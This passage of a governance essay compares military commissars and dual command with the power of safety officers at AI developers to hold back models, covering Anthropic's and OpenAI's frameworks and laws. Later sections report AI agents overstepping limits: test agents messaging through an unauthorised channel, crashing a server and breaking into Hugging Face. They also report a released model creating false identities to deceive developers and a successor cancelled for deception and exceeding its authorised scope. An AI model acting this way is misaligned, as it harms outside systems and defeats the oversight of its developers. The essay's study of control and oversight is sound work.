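Deng Xiaoping used his seniority much more actively. In 1938 he became political commissar of the 129th Division, which Liu Bocheng commanded, and the two men led troops together for the next decade. Liu was the professional soldier, and Kondapalli lists him among the commanders whose victories brought the party to power. But in late 1948, during the Huaihai campaign, one of the largest of the civil war, the party made Deng secretary of the five-man committee that directed its forces, with Liu as an ordinary member. This made the commissar the senior figure in an operation with hundreds of thousands of troops, which the Communists won.

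One success is little evidence that the post works. Deng was exceptionally able, and he had worked with Liu for ten years. The party had also put him in charge of winning, not mainly of checking Liu as Trotsky's commissars had checked the former tsarist officers. He would therefore have had to explain the failure if the committee held back an attack and lost its chance.

### Did political officers help armies fight?

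Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of whether political officers made units fight better or worse. The closest is *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (Lyall and Zhukov, 2025), which studies the secret police officers inside Soviet army units during the Second World War. Lyall and Zhukov deliberately left political officers out of their count. The secret police could detain and punish deserters without a military tribunal, and they commanded companies that stopped soldiers from retreating.

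Lyall and Zhukov tracked 1,048 divisions month by month from June 1941 to May 1945. From service histories they identified 25,079 secret police officers, an average of ten per division at any one time. They used millions of personnel records to calculate what share of each division's monthly losses were killed, missing or captured, and what share of its soldiers won medals for bravery. They then estimated what changed when a division had twice as many secret police, using a statistical model that allowed each division, battle and month to have its own normal level of losses.

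Doubling their number was associated with a drop of 1.4 percentage points in the share of soldiers who went missing and a rise of 0.52 points in the share killed. In an average division, that meant about two fewer soldiers missing and three more dead each month. The share who won medals, which Lyall and Zhukov treat as a sign of initiative, fell by 0.34 points. They argue that fear makes reluctant soldiers obey, but also makes eager ones avoid anything that might attract attention, including doing more than they were told. They found a similar pattern in 526 land battles from 75 wars between 1939 and 2011. Armies that placed units behind their own troops to stop them fleeing had fewer missing soldiers but more casualties, and their countries were less likely to win.

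The secret police sent more officers to units where they expected soldiers to run, and the statistical model may not fully correct for this. Medals also depend on recommendations, which an officer under close watch may be slower to make. The larger problem for a study of dual command is that the secret police punished soldiers but did not share decisions with the division's commander. The findings therefore support the complaint that a threatening watcher discourages initiative, but they do not show the effect of requiring a second signature.

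In *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, Matthews (2022) studied political officers in dictatorships from 1950 to 2010, but he measured coups instead of battles. He found strong evidence that political officers prevent coup attempts, though they were not especially effective at defeating an attempt already under way. They can notice a plot early because they are spread across the army and report upward, but once a coup begins they are isolated and have no force of their own.

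Similarly, a safety officer may do more good by hearing about a problem while engineers are still training the model than by objecting just before its release. The comparison is loose, though, because coup plotters have already stopped obeying the rules, while a company's engineers will usually respect a formal veto.

### Why the timing misleads

Comparing the Red Army's results with and without commissars cannot fill the gap in the research, because the timing would make commissars look harmful whether or not they were. The army had commissars from July 1941 to October 1942, when it suffered some of the worst defeats in its history. In November 1942, a month after the Presidium abolished the commissars, it launched the counter-offensive that trapped a German army at Stalingrad. But they had come back because the army was already collapsing, and they left after its commanders had gained more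 than a year of hard experience.

It is also hard to isolate the effect of commissars by comparing countries. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) explains how well authoritarian armies fight by looking at how they promote officers, train troops, arrange command and manage information. A ruler who fears a coup may well interfere with all four because, as *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2018) argues, many of the skills that help an army win a conventional war also make it more threatening to the leaders at home. Even a pressing foreign threat may overcome such fears only slowly and partially. An army with commissars may therefore fight badly because its ruler promoted loyal mediocrities or discouraged realistic training.

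A version of this is happening in Russia now. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Concerned About Army's Loyalty, Putin Boosts Role of Political Commissars*, Vladimir Putin began to restore political officers in 2018 and expanded the system during the war in Ukraine because he worried about the army's reliability. Many officers and soldiers despise the political officers. If a unit with a political officer fights poorly, he may be one of the causes, or he may be there because the unit's morale was already bad.

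A fairer test would compare similar units of the same army, fighting at the same time, with and without commissars. Frunze's gradual changeover after 1925 came fairly close to this, but the army chose which units to change based on how much it trusted their commanders, and it did little fighting in those years.

### The last word and the blame

The decrees are better evidence of who was responsible for a battle than of how well the armies fought. In 1918 the commander alone answered for the battle, but in 1941 the commissar answered for it too. He had gained a share of command, but he could no longer object without also having to deliver results. If the high command wanted a town taken by nightfall, he and the commander both had to take it, and both faced blame if they failed.

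A political officer with the last word can choose the plan as well as stop it, so his superiors will reasonably hold him responsible for whether it works. The organisation then has something close to a single commander again, possibly one with less military training, without an independent check on him. Deng's position in 1948 worked because he was fit to direct a campaign, but it would not have worked as a way to restrain one.

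Suppose an AI developer gives its safety officer the last word on everything to do with its models. The chief executive tells her that a rival will release a similar model next week and that the company needs new revenue to pay for its computers. If she had only a veto, she could refuse the release and leave him to find the money, but now she is responsible for finding it too. Investors will judge her on sales as well as accidents, and engineers will ask why she is leaving their work unused. After a year or two, she may weigh the risks much as he used to.

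The company could try to protect her by giving her the final say without making her responsible for the business, which is the arrangement Li Dexin complained about. She could order expensive changes without bearing the expense, while the chief executive answered for plans he had not chosen. A veto has a milder form of this problem, since its holder may not bear the losses from stopping a safe model. But with a veto, the chief executive still chooses the plan and answers for the results.

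## Who can hold back a model at AI developers

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given a safety officer the kind of authority that Deng had over Liu. Anthropic asks for two signatures on its main risk decisions, one of them the chief executive's. At OpenAI, safety staff advise and the chief executive decides, but a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can stop him. Both companies wrote most of these rules themselves and can change them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

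### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months to explain what its models can do, what safeguards they have, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The company's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it.

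The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Together they make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release.

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) since the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and in October 2024 it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Besides signing reports, the RSO reviews major contracts, checks that the policy has enough resources, handles reports that the company has broken it, and interprets unclear wording in it.

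Once the two have approved a report, they must promptly share it, along with their decisions and the internal criticism, with the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body separate from management that Anthropic briefs on risk. Ordinarily, neither the board nor the trust has to agree to anything.

The board and the trust do have to approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the RSO, if an argument about what rivals are doing plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. For example, Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own were putting the world at high risk, but argue that holding its model back would achieve little because other companies were selling equally dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis.

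Asking for extra consent makes sense here, because every developer could use the same argument at once, each pointing at the others. The weak point is the word "major". The policy does not ask the board or the trust to decide how large a role the argument played, and the RSO settles questions of interpretation. An executive who wanted to avoid a vote could write the report so that the argument about rivals looked incidental.

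### If the two signatories disagree

Anthropic has not published a rule for what happens when the chief executive wants to go ahead and the RSO does not. The policy most likely requires both to approve, because it assigns the decision to both of them and separately lists approving relevant development and deployment decisions among the RSO's duties. That duty would make little sense if the chief executive could proceed without the RSO's approval.

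But the policy has no rule as blunt as Trotsky's on unsigned orders. A determined chief executive could argue that he and the RSO have to reach some decision, that the RSO is on his staff, and that somebody has to break the tie. The policy doesn't provide a tie-breaker, a deadline for signing or an appeal.

Anthropic's policy also provides no reliable way to bring a dispute between the two signatories to anyone else's attention. The duty to inform the board and the trust begins only when both signatories approve a report, so if the RSO refuses, the people best placed to settle the dispute might not hear about it. The RSO could call a director, the trust gets regular briefings, and employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, on which the board receives quarterly updates. None of these helps much when the release is only days away. PLA units, by contrast, must refer upward any problem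 they cannot resolve. Anthropic could fix this by adding one sentence that requires the two signatories to report a refusal as promptly as an approval.

In the earlier example, the Friday model gives hackers far too much help and is due for release on Monday. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report for each release, so the latest one might be two months old. If the company judges the new model significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of the new model when it releases it. But the approval procedure mentions only Risk Reports and the plans that follow from them, not these interim analyses. The RSO's power over Monday's release would therefore rest mainly on the general duty to approve relevant deployment decisions.

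Anthropic sets thresholds for only some dangers: chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research. None covers customers using a model to break into networks. The RSO could still treat hacking as a catastrophic risk, since a Risk Report may cover other threats, but would have to make the case without a threshold to cite.

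Earlier RSOs had a stronger basis for objecting to a model because they could point to a missing safeguard. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre for AI governance, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

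Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The chief executive can still pause in other circumstances, even if the RSO has not objected. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Amodei announced a pause on general releases in November. Still, the company's main protection against a dangerous release used to be a rule, at least on paper, and is now largely the judgement of two people.

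### Internal use and outside reviewers at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy covers internal deployment, but many of its requirements take effect after engineers have started using the model. A Risk Report must cover an internal model only if its risks of sabotage or automated research go significantly beyond those of models in an earlier report. Any model that does large-scale research with full autonomy automatically meets this test. Once Anthropic decides that an internal model has gone well beyond those it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Its next Risk Report must explain how it decided to deploy the model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

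Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on that review. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes a newer and simpler measure. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The company calls the rule experimental.

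A fixed wait of this kind takes effect without anyone having to object, and it gives a safety officer time to read the test results. Anthropic would benefit more if it also applied the wait to releases, where the pressure to hurry is probably greatest.

Outside reviewers have less influence over timing. Anthropic must commission an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that the omissions are serious enough to require a review, so none of them can block one alone by calling the omissions minor. The trust can also request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers.

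The reviewers can embarrass Anthropic but cannot hold back a release. They receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic gives them 30 days to comment in public. By then the model may have been on sale for weeks.

### OpenAI's advisers

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group (SAG) of company leaders from different departments examines the evidence and recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes all the final decisions and accepts any remaining risk.

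At OpenAI, Friday's model would first go through automated tests, and SAG would receive the results in a Capabilities Report. Hacking is one of the three dangers the framework tracks most closely, along with biological and chemical weapons and AI systems that speed up AI research. If SAG decided that the model had reached the High threshold for hacking, the model would need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it could be released under OpenAI's rules. A second report would describe those safeguards. SAG could then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and suggest better ones or a narrower release.

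OpenAI's chief executive can reject SAG's recommendation and release the model, whereas joint approval would require both to agree. He does not have to wait for the recommendation either. If test results arrive late on Friday, he can release the model on Monday even if SAG has not finished reviewing them. OpenAI states, "for the avoidance of doubt", that its leadership can make decisions without the group's participation and that SAG cannot "filibuster".

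SAG itself decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear, and it approves the descriptions of how each danger could arise. These powers determine which models are examined carefully, but not what happens to a model that does badly.

The framework is stricter than Anthropic's rules in one respect. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, which for hacking means roughly that it can break into many well-protected systems without human help, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. SAG would need to persuade others only that the model had reached the threshold, not that halting was a good idea. But the chief executive still makes the final decision, so he would also decide whether the new safeguards were good enough for development to resume.

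OpenAI has now had to apply this rule. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused work on a model called Astra because it might have reached the Critical threshold. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because the old version no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI was still using the old thresholds on 1 September, when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for hacking.

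Who prepares the evidence for SAG is also in dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

OpenAI is also freer than Anthropic to lower its standards because of a rival. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival, which Anthropic has not promised to do. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI's leadership can decide that it has met them, while Anthropic needs the consent of its board and the trust.

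### The committee that can stop OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI's real check on a release comes from above the chief executive. The framework lets the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a four-person panel led by Zico Kolter, review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, which goes further than a veto. It could even reverse a decision to hold a model back.

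In October 2025 the committee's power became part of OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both supervise charities, and OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, had to satisfy them before it could restructure its business. California's agreement was a memorandum of understanding, and Delaware's was a statement that its attorney general did not object. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a for-profit company.

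Under the agreements, the SSC belongs to the foundation and oversees safety and security in model development and deployment. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security questions, the for-profit company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Because the SSC may go beyond the thresholds, it doesn't have to argue over which dangers a narrow veto covers. The agreements also make the SSC's power harder to remove, since a company that broke a commitment to two attorneys general would have to explain itself to them. SAG, by contrast, reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework but can only make recommendations, so management could rewrite the framework over SAG's objections unless the board stepped in.

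However, the SSC can veto a release but doesn't have to approve it, so Friday's model goes out on Monday if the committee does nothing. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" but no minimum time to study a model before release. If its members first hear of the hacking results on Tuesday, they can still order safeguards or press for the model's withdrawal, but hackers will have had it for a day. OpenAI could prevent this by sending the committee every SAG recommendation that its leadership intends to reject, then waiting a few days before release.

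Nobody in this structure has a clear right to act alone in an emergency. When a severe risk develops quickly, OpenAI can ask SAG for an urgent review, and the group's chair is supposed to coordinate an immediate response with the leadership. The chair can therefore reach the chief executive quickly but has no stated power to switch a model off.

### Internal deployment and embedded assessors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to important AI agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what its models can do. A model rated High for hacking needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, and one rated Critical needs them during development.

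OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote separately from its Preparedness Framework to meet legal requirements, covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where a model might get around the people and systems overseeing it. Its threshold for harm starts at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far lower than that of the Preparedness Framework, which covers only disasters that would kill or badly injure people in the thousands or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions.

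OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's practical safeguards in more detail, with separate measures for research, internal deployment and release. During research, the company contains models in isolated test environments. Once employees start using a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. These measures could well prevent more harm than requiring a sign-off, but they do not give anyone the power to refuse approval.

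Anthropic and OpenAI now also have embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the developer under agreed terms of access and publication. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and wants them to have access like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires an embedded assessor's consent for a release. Embedded assessors resemble the PLA commissar in that they report to people outside the organization they work in, but they lack his seat on the committee.

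### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers have mostly left the decision with management. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, comes closest to a formal approval stage. When a model reaches one of the framework's capability levels, the company prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model is released. The company extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The governance bodies are councils within Google, so the company is reviewing its own models.

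Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 left the final decision to a leadership team, which could approve a release, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, staff made a recommendation and executive officers or their delegates decided whether to accept it. xAI's framework of August 2025 relied on "risk owners", employees responsible for reducing a particular danger, but that responsibility does not in itself include the power to refuse a release.

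### What the law requires

None of the main laws requires a developer to give a safety officer a veto. Under California's SB 53, a large developer's safety framework must describe the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow it. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models to the state, normally every three months, and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

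SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promised in its framework to release no model without the safety officer's signature would therefore break the law if it released one anyway. This could make a voluntary veto much stronger, provided the developer writes it into the framework.

It is not clear that either company's promise is binding under California law. Anthropic meets SB 53's requirements through separate compliance documents, so the two signatures in its policy are legally required only if those documents repeat them. OpenAI treats the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under the act. That document rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it does not name the person who decides, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for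 more detail on how OpenAI makes deployment decisions. A regulator might treat those details as part of the legal commitment or as background.

New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version required large developers to make senior staff responsible for compliance, and it would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Even the June version let the developer initially decide which risks were unreasonable, and it gave no officer inside the company the power to refuse a release.

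The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest on internal responsibility. Signing is voluntary, but gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must make different people responsible for overseeing severe risks at board level, managing them, supporting and monitoring the managers, and providing assurance that this system works. The senior person in charge of support and monitoring must not also run the research or product work that creates the risk.

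That last rule comes closer than anything else in these laws and codes to requiring a second officer. It separates the checker from the person being checked, which Anthropic did not do when it gave the RSO's job to its chief science officer. But it does not give the checker a veto. A signatory promises to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, and its own leadership can make that judgement. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes, but OpenAI has not said whether that board could refuse a European release that the chief executive had approved.

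Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. This would probably be slow, since officials first need evidence of a problem, and it would usually come after release.

### The arrangements compared

The table shows who decides under the companies' own rules and, for OpenAI's committee, under the agreements with the attorneys general. The last row is based on documents from 2025.

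| Arrangement | Who must consent | Who can override the checker | Whom the checker answers to | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary case | Chief executive and RSO | No rule for a disagreement | Not stated for the RSO; board and LTBT receive approved reports | Partly; much of the reporting comes afterwards |
| Anthropic, if the case rests largely on rivals' risks | Chief executive, RSO, board and LTBT | No override stated | The LTBT is separate from management | Same as above |
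| OpenAI, SAG | Chief executive or his designee; SAG only advises | Chief executive or his designee | OpenAI's leadership, which appoints it | Major new agents; more safeguards for High and Critical models |
| OpenAI, SSC | Nobody, but the SSC can halt a release | No override for the chief executive | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Oversees development, but the stated power to halt concerns releases |
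| Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft | Internal councils or senior executives | Management keeps the final decision | Company management | At Google DeepMind, large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research |

Anthropic's arrangement comes closest to dual command. The chief executive and the RSO share a decision, and on the most likely reading neither can make it alone. This is more like Trotsky's system, in which commissars countersigned commanders' orders, than the modern PLA, where the commissar can lose a committee vote and has to accept the result. An RSO can refuse to sign without winning over any of the chief executive's subordinates. But the RSO shares only decisions about risk, while a PLA commissar is jointly responsible for everything his unit does.

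SAG only advises. It has expertise and a guaranteed place in the normal procedure, but the chief executive may reject its view or decide without it. In military terms, SAG and the staff who make recommendations to Microsoft's executives are closer to an American commander's foreign policy adviser than to a commissar.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is more like a higher party committee that can cancel a unit's plan than a political officer who shares command, because its members do not run the company alongside the chief executive. On paper, the SSC has more power than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), since no one in management can outvote or overrule it. But the RSO is better placed to use the power of the office, because the RSO receives the evidence and the criticism before the decision. The SSC depends on OpenAI's leadership to show it anything it might want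 to stop while there is still time.

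## How the power to stop has been used

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has seen at least some models early enough to delay them. In May 2026, its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models," according to The Verge's coverage of the trial (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

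Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes more of the transcript. Kolter added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or data before its final review, which had also delayed models. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. The public still does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why.

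The delays may have had little to do with catastrophic risk. In a 2025 interview carried by Fortune, Kolter said his panel dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which includes chatbots that harm people's mental health. He had been chair for more than a year by then, so two formal requests by May 2026 is not many.

The requests for information are probably more revealing. Suppose the committee asks for a missing test result and the model goes out a week late because the engineers need time to produce it. The committee has then delayed the release without vetoing it, which is closer to joint approval than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests. Not For Private Gain also reports that OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general promised the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract,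 so outsiders cannot tell whether that right covers every release. If it does, the committee can hold a model back by not having finished its review.

The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. OpenAI's managers may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that managers could easily accept. A short delay to a minor model would do the company little harm. A refusal just before a launch that investors were counting on would be a much better test, and nothing in the testimony suggests that the committee had faced one. OpenAI also had good reason in that trial to present its nonprofit's oversight as effective.

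### Hugging Face and the decisions nobody checked

Kolter testified on 12 May. According to Not For Private Gain, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began exchanging messages that same day through a channel they were not supposed to have. Two months later, some of those agents broke into Hugging Face. The campaign used OpenAI's own reports and press accounts to piece together what the company's staff knew.

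| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May | A team saw agents from separate tests sending each other messages | They did not understand what it meant |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test | They advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 4 to 7 July | The agents had crashed an internal server | They patched the server and resumed testing |
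| Mid-July | For about a week after the attack, they did not know that OpenAI's models were behind it | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had made the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI's own models were responsible | The company disclosed this publicly |

On these dates, engineers and incident responders were deciding whether to keep a test running, and nobody was proposing to release anything. The holder of a veto over releases can't use it until somebody proposes a release. That person might have blocked these models months later, after the damage to Hugging Face.

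Tying safety checks to release may even have made the incident more likely, because engineers with limited time will naturally finish the safeguards that someone is going to inspect. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that its released products had at the time, and later concluded from its own testing that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not cover every test in which a model could use tools.

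A second officer could have helped if her power had covered testing. The best opportunity was probably 7 July, when OpenAI resumed the tests three days after the agents had crashed a server. If restarting a test after an incident had required the consent of someone outside the team, that person could have asked what caused the crash and whether it could happen again. But she would have needed to understand the answer. The team that saw the messages in May missed their significance.

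It is unknown whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. The committee oversees development as well as release, so these events were arguably its business, and OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. But Not For Private Gain points out that its members are part-time directors and finds no public sign that they have their own staff. Such a committee would have learned about the crash only if the people running the tests, or their managers, chose to report it. The PLA's rule that units must report accidents immediately would have helped here.

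OpenAI has since given its staff a stronger power to stop a test. When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system now alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the responders needed a reason to stop the test. A disagreement between the safety and research teams should also lead to a pause, since they would not have established that the alarm was false.

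This monitoring is the closest thing OpenAI has to a power to stop a dangerous model without first asking the chief executive, and it suits an emergency better than a committee does. It needs a lot of computing power, roughly a fifth of what the monitored models use, and it works only on behaviour that the monitors identify as dangerous.

OpenAI's incident was unusually serious, but other developers have the same weakness. *Not For Private Gain* notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems after staff accidentally left them in test environments that were not sealed off.

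### The dispute over the Preparedness team

A committee can judge only the evidence it is given, and at OpenAI the Preparedness team collected much of that evidence. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Lopatto and Field, Kolter still listed it among the company's safety groups when he testified in May, and said that about 200 people worked on safety in total.

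The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added the company's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said on 18 August. The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

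The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. According to TNW, neither side disputes that OpenAI gave responsibility for dangers such as biology and hacking to senior staff in existing teams. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. Whether Preparedness still exists as a team, now that its leader has moved and other groups cover its subjects, is partly a matter of definition.

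The change could still affect decisions about releases. TNW observes that no single team now has the whole picture, but it also gives the case for the new arrangement, which is that a central risk team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists who sit with the engineers may notice problems sooner. A second officer would have to assemble the case against a release from several teams, each of which also has a model to finish. This would be less of a problem if Jain can require those teams to give her their evidence. OpenAI did slow a model for safety reasons within days of the reported change, so it could still recognise a danger.

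### GPT-6 Astra: slowed in August, released in September

On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios thought OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over hacking.

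OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra was Critical, which made the rule much more useful. If it had waited for proof, it would have kept developing the model under the old security for weeks.

But the rule was not the only reason for the slowdown. OpenAI also stopped some of its training for two weeks. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), and the framework had committed it to pausing. Yet OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused the training after the incident to strengthen its systems. A company whose models had just attacked someone else's systems would have been under heavy pressure to slow down anyway, so Astra is weak evidence that a written rule would be enough without that pressure.

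By September OpenAI had better evidence about both the danger and its safeguards. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks, which settled the Critical rating. But it also refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its normal safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

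OpenAI judged these safeguards sufficient and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In September it released Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed (OpenAI, 2026). It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities at first.

OpenAI used "we" throughout its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, and did not name the person or body that made these decisions. Under the company's rules, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would have advised and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee would have decided, but that does not show whether they agreed. SAG may have pushed for the slowdown against Altman's reluctance, or Altman may have ordered it himself before SAG had finished advising. The slowdown would be a success for a second officer only in the first case, since in the other it would show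 only that Altman was cautious at the time.

Whoever decided also had no finished standard to apply. OpenAI had said it would update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, because the existing version did not specify safeguards for such a model. Not For Private Gain complains that the company had not done so when it rated Astra Critical, and was improvising. OpenAI was therefore working out what safeguards a Critical model needed while deciding whether Astra's were good enough. An adviser who thought they were too weak could not have cited a written requirement.

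Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes findings that the UK's AI Security Institute published on 28 September. In simulations, the released Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, still found the behaviour concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked targets that it had described as real.

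OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both sets of results can be accurate, since the institute and the company tested different situations. But anyone who approved the release based on the company's own tests had incomplete evidence, and a second signature from someone who had read the same results would not have added to that evidence.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled before release

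A few weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI scrapped its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports Jain's explanation that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the evidence came from two evaluations, one measuring whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it reported what it had done. GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on both.

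This decision probably depended more on judgement than the August slowdown did, because deception and overreach are not among the three dangers that the Preparedness Framework tracks most closely. But OpenAI had said that a model as good at hacking as Astra must meet a very high standard of alignment, so GPT-6.1 may have failed under the framework too. The company has not said which reasoning it used.

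The cancellation also hurt OpenAI. The company announced it the day before DevDay, its event for software developers, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which makes it less convincing to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, as Jackson expected sceptics to do because a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults.

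Again, no published account appears to name who decided. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes the choice to OpenAI, as Jackson does. Jain explained the decision in public, which suggests she had a part in it, but she may not have been able to stop the release by herself. If she refused to approve the model and Altman accepted her refusal, the case would be the best evidence so far that a safety officer can stop a major launch, but if Altman made the decision and she presented it, the case would be weak evidence of her power.

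### Should a company make this decision alone?

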